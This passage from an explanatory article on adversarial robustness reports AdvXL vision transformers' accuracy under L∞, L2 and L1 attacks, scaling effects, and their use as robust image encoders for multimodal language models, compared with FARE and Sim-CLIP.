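| AdvXL, ViT-H | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Wang and colleagues trained only against L∞ attacks. Accuracy under the unseen L2 and L1 attacks rose by 14.2 and 12.9 points over the previous records, more than the 11.4 points under the L∞ attack. In the 2020 experiments on ResNet-50, L∞ training at large radii had improved resistance to L∞ attacks but weakened resistance to other kinds, a drawback that scaling up did not have. The clean accuracy of 83.9% matches that of an ordinary ConvNeXt-base, though AdvXL needed a much larger network and far more data to reach it.

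Size alone explains little of the improvement. ViT-g has roughly one and a half times as many parameters as ViT-H but gains only 0.6 to 1.2 points under attack and nothing on clean images. Returns may also diminish on small images. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which robustness to pixel attacks rose with model size and generated data but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

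*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested AdvXL networks as image encoders for multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. It compared them with FARE and Sim-CLIP, two versions of CLIP made robust by adversarial fine-tuning. In one test with an L∞ radius of 4/255, the language model scored 40.9 with FARE, 40.7 with Sim-CLIP, 51.2 with AdvXL's ViT-H and 51.0 with its ViT-g. It scored 57.8 with a CLIP model trained with AdvXL, which has only about a third as many parameters as ViT-g. Learning from captions may have mattered more than size, since a language model has to connect images with words.

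L1, L2 and L∞ attacks all change individual pixel values, so these results are weak evidence about robustness to snow, warps or wood grain. The L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base reaches 58.0% accuracy under PGD with radius 4/255 but a UA2 of only 22.3%. AdvXL's UA2 could be well above 22.3%, and measuring it would extend the comparison with ordinary training to networks about ten times as large.
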